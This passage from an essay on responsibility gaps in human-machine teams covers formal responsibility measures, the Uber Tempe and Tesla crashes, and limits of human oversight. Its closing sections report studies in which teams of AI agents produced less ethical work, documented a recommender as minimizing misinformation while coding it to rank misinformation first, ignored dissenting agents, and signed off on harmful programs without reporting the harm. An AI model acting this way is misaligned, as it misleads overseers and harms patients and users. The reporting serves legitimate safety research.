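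It is also possible to ask whose conduct guaranteed the harm, which logicians call "seeing to it". This test reverses the results. If the monitor and the nurse act independently, the three tests give these answers:

| Test | Back-up version | Relay version |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Could have guaranteed a rescue | Both | Neither |
| Guaranteed the harm | Neither | Both |

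The relay version shows why the guarantee test is a poor guide to fault. The nurse can blame the silent monitor, the monitor's maker can blame the switched-off pager, and each excuse depends on the other party's failure. The test is more useful before anything goes wrong, as a warning that the way the work is divided allows such excuses.

An agent may also have a strategy that would prevent the harm but not know which one it is. In Naumov and Tao's example of drawing straws, Bob could have pulled the long straw, but he could not tell which it was. For such cases they consider a stricter definition, which also requires the agent to know the strategy. Suppose the nurse had ten patients and time to visit only one before it was too late. Visiting the right one would have saved the patient, but she had no way of knowing which one that was, so she is not responsible on the stricter definition.

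### Putting one party in charge

Naumov and Tao proved that avoiding responsibility gaps and diffusion requires highly concentrated authority. They call an agent a dictator at some point in a process if the agent can then secure any outcome it wants, whatever the others do. A process is an "elected dictatorship" if someone always becomes a dictator at some point.

When the outcome is yes or no and everyone knows what has already happened, a process has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. In one example, a university dean can decide a matter herself or leave it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result, but the dean remains responsible even when she delegates, because she could have settled the matter either way. A hospital that hands a decision to a group of staff and machines is in much the same position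 if it could have made the decision itself.

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that if agents act in turn and see every earlier move, only an elected dictatorship can avoid diffusion of responsibility. If there are only two agents, avoiding it requires one of them to be a dictator from the start.

The converse is false. Suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress does not override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure. Yet Congress was a dictator at the start, because it could then have either killed the bill or made sure it passed.

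On the ward, the two-agent theorem gives the hospital a reason to accept diffusion. To make the nurse the dictator, the hospital would have to ensure that she could save the patient without the monitor's help, which means having her keep watch herself. The monitor would be the dictator only if the hospital ensured that she could not rescue a patient whom the monitor had missed. Diffusion here is a by-product of having two ways to save a patient's life, although Naumov and Tao regard it as generally undesirable.

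The results are also less restrictive if we care only about harm. Naumov and Tao's condition for avoiding gaps requires someone to be responsible for every outcome, including good ones. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider only responsibility for harm, and find many arrangements without gaps or diffusion in which no one has such complete control.

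The order in which people act can determine who is responsible. In one of their examples, a dance team is disqualified unless a woman and a man turn up in the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles each own red, white and blue costumes. If they choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses first and the others see her choice, either man could match her, so there is diffusion of responsibility. If Ann chooses last, after seeing the men's choices, only she can guarantee a match, so she alone is responsible for a disqualification.

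Changing the order does not always help. In many American states, a prisoner on death row is spared only if a clemency board and the governor both agree. If the board refuses first, neither is responsible, because the board could not have guaranteed clemency and the governor can no longer grant it. The relay version has the same structure. If the monitor sends no page, there is a responsibility gap even when the nurse's pager is on, but if she receives a page and ignores it, she alone is responsible.

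These cases are small enough to check by hand. For larger teams described by a logical formula, Jiang and Naumov proved that deciding whether a team is free of diffusion is Π₂-complete, and deciding whether it is free of gaps is Π₃-complete. So no method can be fast for every such team unless P equals NP, which is an open question.

### How much the nurse adds

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure how much a person contributes to what a human-machine team does over many occasions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's share as

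Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is what the team does and Y is everything the machine has detected, concluded and recommended. H is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible results, so it is 0 for a certain result and 1 for a fair coin toss. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about Z once Y is known. The human's share is 0 if the machine's output determines what the team does, and 1 if the output gives no information about it.

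Suppose the hospital reviews 100 occasions when the nurse might have gone to a patient. The monitor paged her on 20 of them, and she went every time. It was silent on the other 80, but she went anyway on 5 of those.

1. She went on 25 occasions out of 100, so H(Z) is 0.81 bits.
2. After a page, there is no uncertainty about whether she went. After silence, she went 5 times in 80, which leaves 0.34 bits.
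3. The average remaining uncertainty, H(Z | Y), is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.34 = 0.27 bits.
4. Her share is 0.27 / 0.81, or about one third.

If she stopped looking in unprompted, her share would fall to 0, although her job description and her authority would be the same.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while a human operator decides whether to fire. When the weapon's ability to tell the two apart was more than twice the operator's, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent, and at more than three times it was close to 0. These figures assume, among other things, that the operator is rational, knows how good the weapon is, and values the possible results as its designers do. In a later laboratory study, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), they concluded that people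 working with far more capable systems contribute little even when they formally have major roles.

That seriously undermines the view that a human with the final say automatically has meaningful control. But a high score does not prove good control either. The nurse's five extra visits raise her share by the same amount whether she noticed something worrying or entered the room by mistake. If she ignored the monitor and decided by coin toss each time, she would score 1. The measure makes most sense under Douer and Meyer's assumption that the person uses information sensibly.

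An entropy-based measure of responsibility cannot be calculated for a single incident, because entropy depends on how often things happen. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two substitutes for use in investigations. The first compares what a person would believe using only the machine's information, only her own, and both, to work out how much her own information contributed. The second measures how reasonable her choice was, given what she knew. This score equals e raised to the power U(chosen) − U(best), where U is expected benefit, so the best available choice scores 1.

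In the original ward case, these substitutes give sensible results. The nurse had no information of her own about the patient, so she contributed nothing to the judgement that he was well. If staying with her other patients was the best choice given what she knew, it scores 1 for reasonableness. The substitutes work less well in the back-up version. Staying away might also score 1 there, but only because she had skipped the round that would have told her he was in danger. We can count that against her only if we know that the round was her job.

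### The visitor by the bed

Suppose the back-up version also had a visitor sitting idly by the patient's bed, who could have saved him by pressing the call button. Her omission has a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as the monitor's and the nurse's. She also had a sure way to save him, so she is responsible on Naumov and Tao's definition too. The same would be true of each of five more visitors in the room.

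Douer and Meyer's measure doesn't distinguish the visitor from the nurse either. If we extend it to the visitor, and she never presses the button, her share is 0. A nurse who only looks in when paged also scores 0, even if her contract requires hourly rounds, because a duty she always neglects doesn't affect the statistics used to calculate her share.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, though they think moral judgements depend on both. Douer and Meyer distinguish a person's causal contribution from her role. These methods describe who could affect an outcome, or who did, but someone still has to add what each party was supposed to do.

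### Adding roles to the calculation

One approach is to rank possible situations by how normal they are. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) shows that facts about who could have changed an outcome are not enough even to judge what caused it. If lightning and a dropped match would each have started a forest fire, people call both causes. If a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned, most people deny that the antidote saved the drinker. Yet the two cases have the same logical structure, because in each, either of two conditions was enough for the result.

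Halpern and Hitchcock therefore count something as a cause only if the alternative situation that reveals its effect is at least as normal as what actually happened. "Normal" can cover morality, law, an institution's policies and the way a machine is supposed to work. A night on which the monitor pages, or the nurse makes her round, is more normal than the night that occurred. If visitors are not expected to watch patients, an investigator can rank a night on which the visitor raises the alarm as less normal than the actual night, and her failure to raise it then no longer counts as a cause. This account is close to McGrath's account of omissions and, like hers, does not require the monitor to have duties.

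The ranking is open to dispute. Someone who thinks any decent visitor would have pressed the button will rank the situations differently and get a different answer. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this and think people can defend or criticise a ranking with reasons, as lawyers do in court.

Roles can also enter the calculation as a list of assigned tasks. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) describes a plan by its tasks, the agent assigned to each, and the order in which the tasks must happen. Only an agent's failure to do its own tasks can count towards its score, so the visitor, who has no task, scores 0.

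This method also deals well with a nurse who was waiting for a page. Her task was to come when paged, so she could not begin it without a page. If she would have come, she scores 0 and the monitor scores 1. If she would have ignored the page, they score 1/2 each. If we think there was a 20 per cent chance that she would have ignored it, her degree of blame is 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1, and the monitor's is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9. Alechina and colleagues suggest assuming that agents meant to do their tasks unless there is explicit evidence otherwise, which would reduce the nurse's degree of blame to 0.

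But the method covers only plans that succeed if everyone does what the plan assigns. In the threshold variant, the monitor worked as specified and the nurse was ready to come, but the patient was still harmed. Nobody failed at an assigned task, because the mistake was in the plan. To account for that mistake, an investigator has to add the tasks of the people who made the plan, such as testing the threshold, maintaining the sensor and checking which patients the learned model misses.

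Adding those tasks also solves a problem with the monitor's score of 0.9, which is little use to a family if the monitor cannot answer for anything. The investigator can treat the page as the result of human tasks, so that the monitor pages if the maker chose a sound threshold and the hospital maintained the sensor. If only the sensor was neglected and the nurse would have come, the hospital scores 1 and the maker scores 0. If both tasks were neglected, each scores 1/2. The monitor no longer has its own score, which fits Jiang and Naumov's view that responsibility for what artificial agents do should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

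In the learned-model variant, the maker may still score 1 for causing the harm if more varied recordings would have prevented it. Its degree of blame depends on how likely its engineers should have thought such a failure was. An investigator therefore has to decide what a careful maker would have done before putting a probability into the formula.

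## Whether a human supervisor can do the job assigned

The nurse in the original ward case had other patients and no way of knowing that the monitor had failed. Some organisations try to prevent this by appointing a supervisor to watch an automated component and step in when it fails. If the component then fails to act and someone is hurt, the view that a person in control must answer is fair to the supervisor only if she had control. That means she could have noticed the failure and done something about it in time.

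A crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of this because the car's computers and cameras recorded second by second what the machine and its supervisor were doing.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a city road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her. Uber was using the car to test its self-driving software, which was doing the driving. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber test operator, sat alone in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software registered as the car approached at about 44 mph:

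| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | It did not predict that she would enter the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Unknown object or vehicle, alternating | It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | It made the same two predictions again |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | It planned to steer around her |
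| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Steering around her was no longer possible, and a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez took the wheel |

The software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision. Every time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which were evidence that she was moving across the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for jaywalkers, though it had trained its operators to look out for them.

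Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. During that second, the software held off hard braking while it checked the hazard. The operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her that the delay had begun. If braking within the software's limits could still prevent a crash when the second was up, the car would brake. If it could only make the crash less severe, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently. Herzberg's case was of the second kind, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

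Uber also disabled the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 slightly different versions of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

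Vasquez spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On the previous lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records ruled that out. Her lawyers later said she was reading a work messaging program on her work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Either way, she was breaking Uber's rule against using a phone while operating a car.

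The road had street lights, and nothing blocked the operator's view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

### One cause, several contributors, one defendant

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving software. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing causes: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and too little done about the complacency that automation encourages. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and its reports cannot be used as evidence in a civil claim for damages.

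Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) took over the charging decision because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. The Yavapai office found "no basis" for holding Uber criminally liable and referred Vasquez's conduct back to the police, as Insurance Journal reported. She was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

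### Whose job it was in Tempe

The prosecutor's remark is a brief form of role-based attribution, which has five steps in full. Most of them count against Vasquez. She held the role, after at least three weeks of training. Her task was to watch the road and the software, keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls, and take over in an emergency. She knew about jaywalkers and the ban on phones, and she did not do the task.

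It is less certain that Vasquez could have avoided hitting Herzberg than the estimate of two to four seconds suggests. That estimate fits an ordinary driver, who sees a pedestrian and brakes. A supervisor also has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and waiting to be sure of that uses up some of the available time. A conscientious operator could have hesitated and hit Herzberg anyway. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the case from the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether anyone could be expected to respond instantly. That would be a good defence for an operator who was watching the road, but Vasquez was not watching and never had to make the judgment.

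The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. This explains why looking away felt safe. But she set up the phone before the drive began, so the distraction was still partly her own doing. Complacency is a reason to blame her less, because a company that puts people in a situation where many will stop paying attention is partly responsible when they do.

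So an investigator who asks whose job it was finds someone at fault, and then has to ask who should have checked on her, warned her or backed her up:

- **Checking.** Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In less than a year, Uber had caught 18 operators using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.
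- **Warning.** The only alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.
- **Backing up.** Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in each car to record events and could act as another pair of eyes. Uber gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Most of these decisions had a sensible engineering or business reason. But together they left a jaywalker with almost no protection except the attention of one person on a dull night-time loop. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had also become complacent, because it dropped the second employee when everything seemed to be going well.

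The operator's role was explicit, but the roles of the people above her were vague. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no manager whose only job was safety, and no document setting out who was responsible for assessing risks. This makes it much harder to show that any particular manager failed in their duty than to show that an operator did. The company fits Collins's observation that the most powerful people tend to have the vaguest roles.

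### The Tesla that drove under a truck

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its path. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) calculates that he could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck, far longer than in Tempe, but he did nothing. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue, alcohol, drugs or use of a device, and could not establish why he was inattentive. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings and sounded six chimes. Each time, he touched the wheel, which reset the warning sequence, and Autopilot continued.

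The car's emergency braking was not designed to respond to crossing traffic. Federal regulators tested it, found that it worked as designed, and concluded that it had no defect. On a role-based view, then, stopping for this truck was never the machine's task. On that view, the truck driver was responsible first for giving way, and the car's driver was then responsible for stopping.

The board named the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation as the probable cause, but it also found that Autopilot's design had contributed. The design let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. As in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver could use Autopilot's steering on a road where the manual ruled it out. The board also pointed out that a driver can touch a steering wheel without looking at the road,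 so the car's check for contact with the wheel did not show whether he was paying attention.

Tesla shortened the warning intervals after the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a similar crash in March 2019, when another car on partial automation drove under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and lost its roof. Although one driver's inattention may be an individual failing, after a second such crash it is reasonable to suspect the job drivers are given.

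### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with this job. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably. They then ask a person to check the machine's work and to take over in the situations the designers did not know how to automate. Those are the hardest situations, and the person is out of practice when they arise because the machine has been handling the easy ones.

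Bainbridge also wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm could take over the watch, but she asked who would notice if the alarm failed. The ward case raises the same problem, because when a decayed sensor sends healthy readings, someone can watch the screen all night without seeing that anything is wrong. A hospital that appoints someone to watch the monitor therefore has to give her a way of observing the patient that does not depend on the monitor.

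A supervisor's attention can fade even though she is trying to keep watch, which is a lapse of vigilance. She can also become complacent and watch the machine less because it seems not to need watching. Vasquez's 26.5-second glance came about a quarter of an hour after she reached public roads, which is too early for Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention to explain it, so complacency fits better.

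In a 1993 experiment on complacency by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants carried out two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. Participants whose only task was to watch the gauges did much better. The NTSB drew on this line of research when it concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Making a machine more reliable can therefore make it harder to supervise, even if the supervisor's assigned duties stay the same.

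Even a supervisor who receives an alarm needs time to respond. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to take over, and longer if they were holding a device. In a simulator study of non-urgent takeovers by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds. These times run only until the driver takes the controls, and understanding what is happening on the road may take longer. Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to be useful. Volvo's disabled system would have warned Vasquez 2.5 seconds before the impact, which might just have been enough time for an average driver.

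An average response time is also a poor guide to how quickly one person will respond. If half of all drivers need more than three seconds, a company that allows three seconds has designed a system in which half of its supervisors will respond too late.

### People who supervise AI agents

A person who supervises AI agents usually has more time than a driver, but much more to look at. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) synthesises research from medicine, journalism, defence and other fields. It describes supervisors who approve recommendations without checking them, stop responding to alerts because there are too many, and receive more plausible output from several agents than they can verify. One agent's output often becomes another's input, so a mistake can spread before anyone sees it. The paper reports no experiment, and offers its account of how these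 problems contribute to one another as a basis for later testing.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without approving each step in roughly a fifth of sessions, and that experienced users did so in more than two fifths. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble, rather than become complacent. Watching for trouble may be a better way to supervise, but the figures do not show how many failures these users missed.

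Neither habit helps much with omissions. When an agent deletes the wrong file, a supervisor can see the action. If it never runs a security check, she has nothing to approve or interrupt, and she will notice only if she keeps her own list of what it was supposed to do. Keeping that list is the kind of extra work that people usually use agents to avoid.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how human supervisors can take the blame for a system over which they had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish traced the pattern in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, where much of the public criticism fell on operators whose instruments and automation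 had confused them.

Longo argues that the nearest operator tends to get the blame unless an organisation makes people accountable by role. But in the Tempe crash, the Uber operator's clear role made it easier to convict her. This suggests that Longo is right only if the organisation defines explicit roles at every level, up to the top.

I think Vasquez served as a crumple zone that protected Uber in Tempe, but that does not make her innocent. She was the nearest human, and nobody else faced charges. Elish's idea, however, concerns people with limited control, and Vasquez had enough control to put her phone away. A conscientious operator who saw Herzberg, waited a moment for the car to brake, and then braked too late would fit the idea better. That operator could easily have faced the same charge, with the same remark about having one job.

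Whether ordinary people shift blame towards the human in this way is an empirical question, which experiments on blame address.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Many laws and policies require a human to oversee an automated system. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight most of these policies require. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and are poor at telling the two apart.

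His second criticism is more troubling: the rule does not work, yet it makes people feel safe about systems they would otherwise reject. A government can answer every objection to a faulty algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and it can blame the official if the decision is wrong. An ineffective supervisor can therefore be worse than none, because without one, someone would have had to show that the system was safe enough to run alone.

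Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that people can supervise it in the way proposed. The public would be able to review this justification before the agency goes ahead. Uber could not have met that standard in 2018, because hardly anyone looked at the recordings that would have shown how attentive its operators were.

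Supervision may still be useful even if this criticism is right. Green's evidence is mostly about officials who receive a recommendation and decide whether to follow it. A driver or nurse who can see the danger can check the machine's output against what she sees, and people are often good at spotting a pedestrian or noticing that a patient has turned grey.

### Designing a job that a person can do

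After the crash, Uber changed nearly everything that had made Vasquez's job difficult. It put a second person back in the car. A new camera system tracked the operator's attention, chimed when she looked away for several seconds and sent a report to her supervisor. Operators could sit in the driver's seat for no more than four hours per shift, with a break after two. Uber removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on after engineers moved Uber's radars to another frequency. It also limited testing to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

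The radar problem, one of the reasons for doing without a layer of protection, turned out to be solvable. This weakens any claim that the supervisor had to be the last defence. The changes also show the limits of redesigning supervision alone, since the software and the factory brakes probably did more to protect jaywalkers than the chime did.

Some fixes make supervision worse. Ahmed and colleagues report that detailed explanations, meant to help people check a system, can overload them until they accept its output. More alerts can have the same effect. A better approach is to test the supervisors as well as the machine. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they catch. A hospital could run similar drills, occasionally withholding a monitor's page while a second nurse stands ready to respond, to measure how often staff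 notice when a monitor fails to alert them.

A supervisor must also be able to disagree with the machine. Longo argues that people need to be able to understand, contest and answer for what a system does, at every stage from design to review. Otherwise they may remain formally responsible after losing any practical chance to interrupt or dissent. To contest a system, an operator needs access to the reasons for its output, the authority to overrule it, and enough time to consider the reasons and act. Authority is the easiest of these to grant only on paper. If a hospital allows nurses to override the monitor but reprimands them for every unnecessary check, few will override it, yet a manager can still cite the policy as proof that they were free to.

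The reasons shown to the supervisor must include why an automated component has not acted. For example, a monitor's screen could note that the last good reading was 40 minutes ago.

### When the supervisor is at fault

A supervisor's failure to step in is her fault, rather than evidence of an impossible job, if all of these conditions hold:

1. She knew that stepping in was her task, and when she was supposed to do it.
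2. She could detect the failure, through a warning or through information that did not come from the failed component.
3. She had enough time, measured by how trained people in that position actually perform.
4. She had the authority and the means to act, and would not have suffered for using them.
5. The watch was one that people can sustain, given its length, its other tasks and the help available.
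6. She failed because of something she could have avoided.

The organisation should have to show that the first five conditions hold, because it designed the job and has the records. If it never measured how its supervisors perform, it has little basis for saying that this one fell below the standard.

Vasquez's case clearly meets the second, fourth and sixth conditions. The first is doubtful in borderline cases because "truly imminent" is a vague instruction, and the third is doubtful for an operator who hesitated. The fifth is the weakest because Uber gave her a monotonous task and removed the second person from the car. None of these doubts applies to what she did, which was stream a television show. An operator doesn't need a second person in the car or exceptional vigilance to avoid doing that. She was therefore at fault, though she probably would not have been if she had only been slow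 to react.

The Williston driver is harder to judge. He had ten seconds to brake, but Tesla had sold him a system that let him go nearly six minutes without touching the wheel, and nobody knows why he wasn't looking. It seems fair to say that he failed in his role by not paying attention, and to leave open how much he was to blame.

In the ward case, the nurse's omission fails the second condition in all three variants. The hospital could change that by having someone watch a bank of screens all night, but then the job would probably fail the fifth. Regular rounds are a better assignment because they are short, they involve looking at the patient, and a nurse can remember whether she made them. If she skips one without good reason, she is responsible for that failure, even if the monitor should also have paged.

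## What AI agents do when one is given responsibility for safety

A hospital could also ask AI agents to catch failures, since they do not get bored overnight. But several agents working together may each leave a problem to the others, as people do. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group does less because others could act. The psychological term describes behaviour, while Naumov and Tao's formal notion of the same name concerns who could have prevented a harm.

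### Bystanders with and without a job

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. One participant, actually a recording, said he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke, and beg for help. Each student believed either that she was the only one listening or that one or four others could hear him too. The others were also recordings, and she had no way of knowing what they were doing.

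By the end of the seizure, 85 per cent of the students who thought they were alone had gone for help. The figure was 62 per cent for those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent for those who thought four were. Many of those who did not go had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the man was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought that the presence of others spread the responsibility and the potential blame, and let each student suppose that someone else was already helping.

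If five people each have a 31 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one of them does is 84 per cent, so by the end of the seizure the victim would have been about as likely to get help with five listeners as with one. The main harm was delay, since after 45 seconds about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, but none of those who believed four others were listening had done so.

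Nobody in that experiment had the job of helping. In *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, Moriarty (1975) staged thefts of a radio from a beach blanket in New York. People who had agreed to watch the owner's belongings were more likely to notice the theft and, if they noticed, more likely to stop it.

A role can make people more likely to help in an emergency even when the role has nothing to do with the emergency. In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues (1988) staged a choking fit during a group exercise. Most ordinary members did not help, but those the experimenters had made leaders were quite likely to, even though helping broke the rules of the exercise.

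### Teams that behave worse than their members

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that, for some models, a team of AI agents was less safe than a single agent, even though team members can check each other's work. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten tasks asked for business proposals in situations based on real cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies and others, and two asked for software. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers measured for the proposals against principles that Anthropic publishes for its models.

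In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from borrowers who often refinanced or paid late fees, many of them poor or from minorities. An agent working alone refused to target these people and suggested helping them manage their money instead. A team of agents proposed marketing loans in areas with low household incomes and planned documents to defend the practice to regulators.

Single agents refused more often than teams, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the difference in ethics scores. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also rated the teams' proposals less ethical.

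The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers split up the work, and agents with narrow tasks such as financial projections did not consider ethics. Some agents objected, but other agents ignored them and stopped sending them emails. In a software task, one agent wrote documentation saying that a news recommender would minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked likely misinformation first. Of the 50 articles the program recommended, 44 were false, compared with 10 for a single agent's program. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

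Shen and colleagues suggested that each agent had assumed ethics was someone else's responsibility, but they did not measure this. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on the proposals and one software task but remained on the news recommender. They found no general gap for two OpenAI models. With one of these, GPT-4.1, the single agents' proposals were already about as bad as the teams'.

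### One coder against a manager and eight

Several of the same researchers then looked for the cause by comparing a single coding agent with a team of nine in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). In the team, a manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who shared a workspace but could not message each other. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

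In the main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, and according to the instructions, a missed case would be fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget was enough to treat only 14, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that their program treated.

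With Mythos Preview, the strongest model, the team's average safety score was nearly 60 points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6, the two weakest models.

In the Mythos result, the ordinary team did little or no better than random selection. The best remedy raised the team's score by 84 points on a 100-point scale, so without it the team must have caught fewer than one case in six on average. A hospital that spent the whole budget on 14 patients picked at random would catch one in seven.

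Stronger models do not always make worse teams. In a second task, the agents had to build a program that recommends 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of them false, and the false ones tended to attract more views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from that of one agent, or even from the same team's behavior on another task.

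### What the teams failed to do

A program that sends a patient with sepsis home fails to act, much like the silent monitor on the ward. In these experiments, that often happened after everyone on the team had failed to check the finished program.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts and record, for each run, whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, whether any agent saw it miss patients who needed treatment, and whether any agent then tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents, even though a team had nine members who could have run the test. Some agents that found the harm said that a colleague should fix it or argued that it did not need fixing, while others signed off without mentioning it.

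The agents were not necessarily careless. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that goes beyond its assignment can also do damage. Each coder had a clear job, but in the ordinary team no member was responsible for the safety of the whole program.

Srinivasan and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much these behaviours mattered. They first calculated how many points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team, adjusting for differences between models. They then repeated the calculation, also adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. If those behaviours explain an arrangement's advantage, most of that advantage should disappear in the second calculation.

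| Arrangement | Gain on sepsis task (points) | Gain left after adjustment | Share accounted for | Gain on news task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% | 8.5 |
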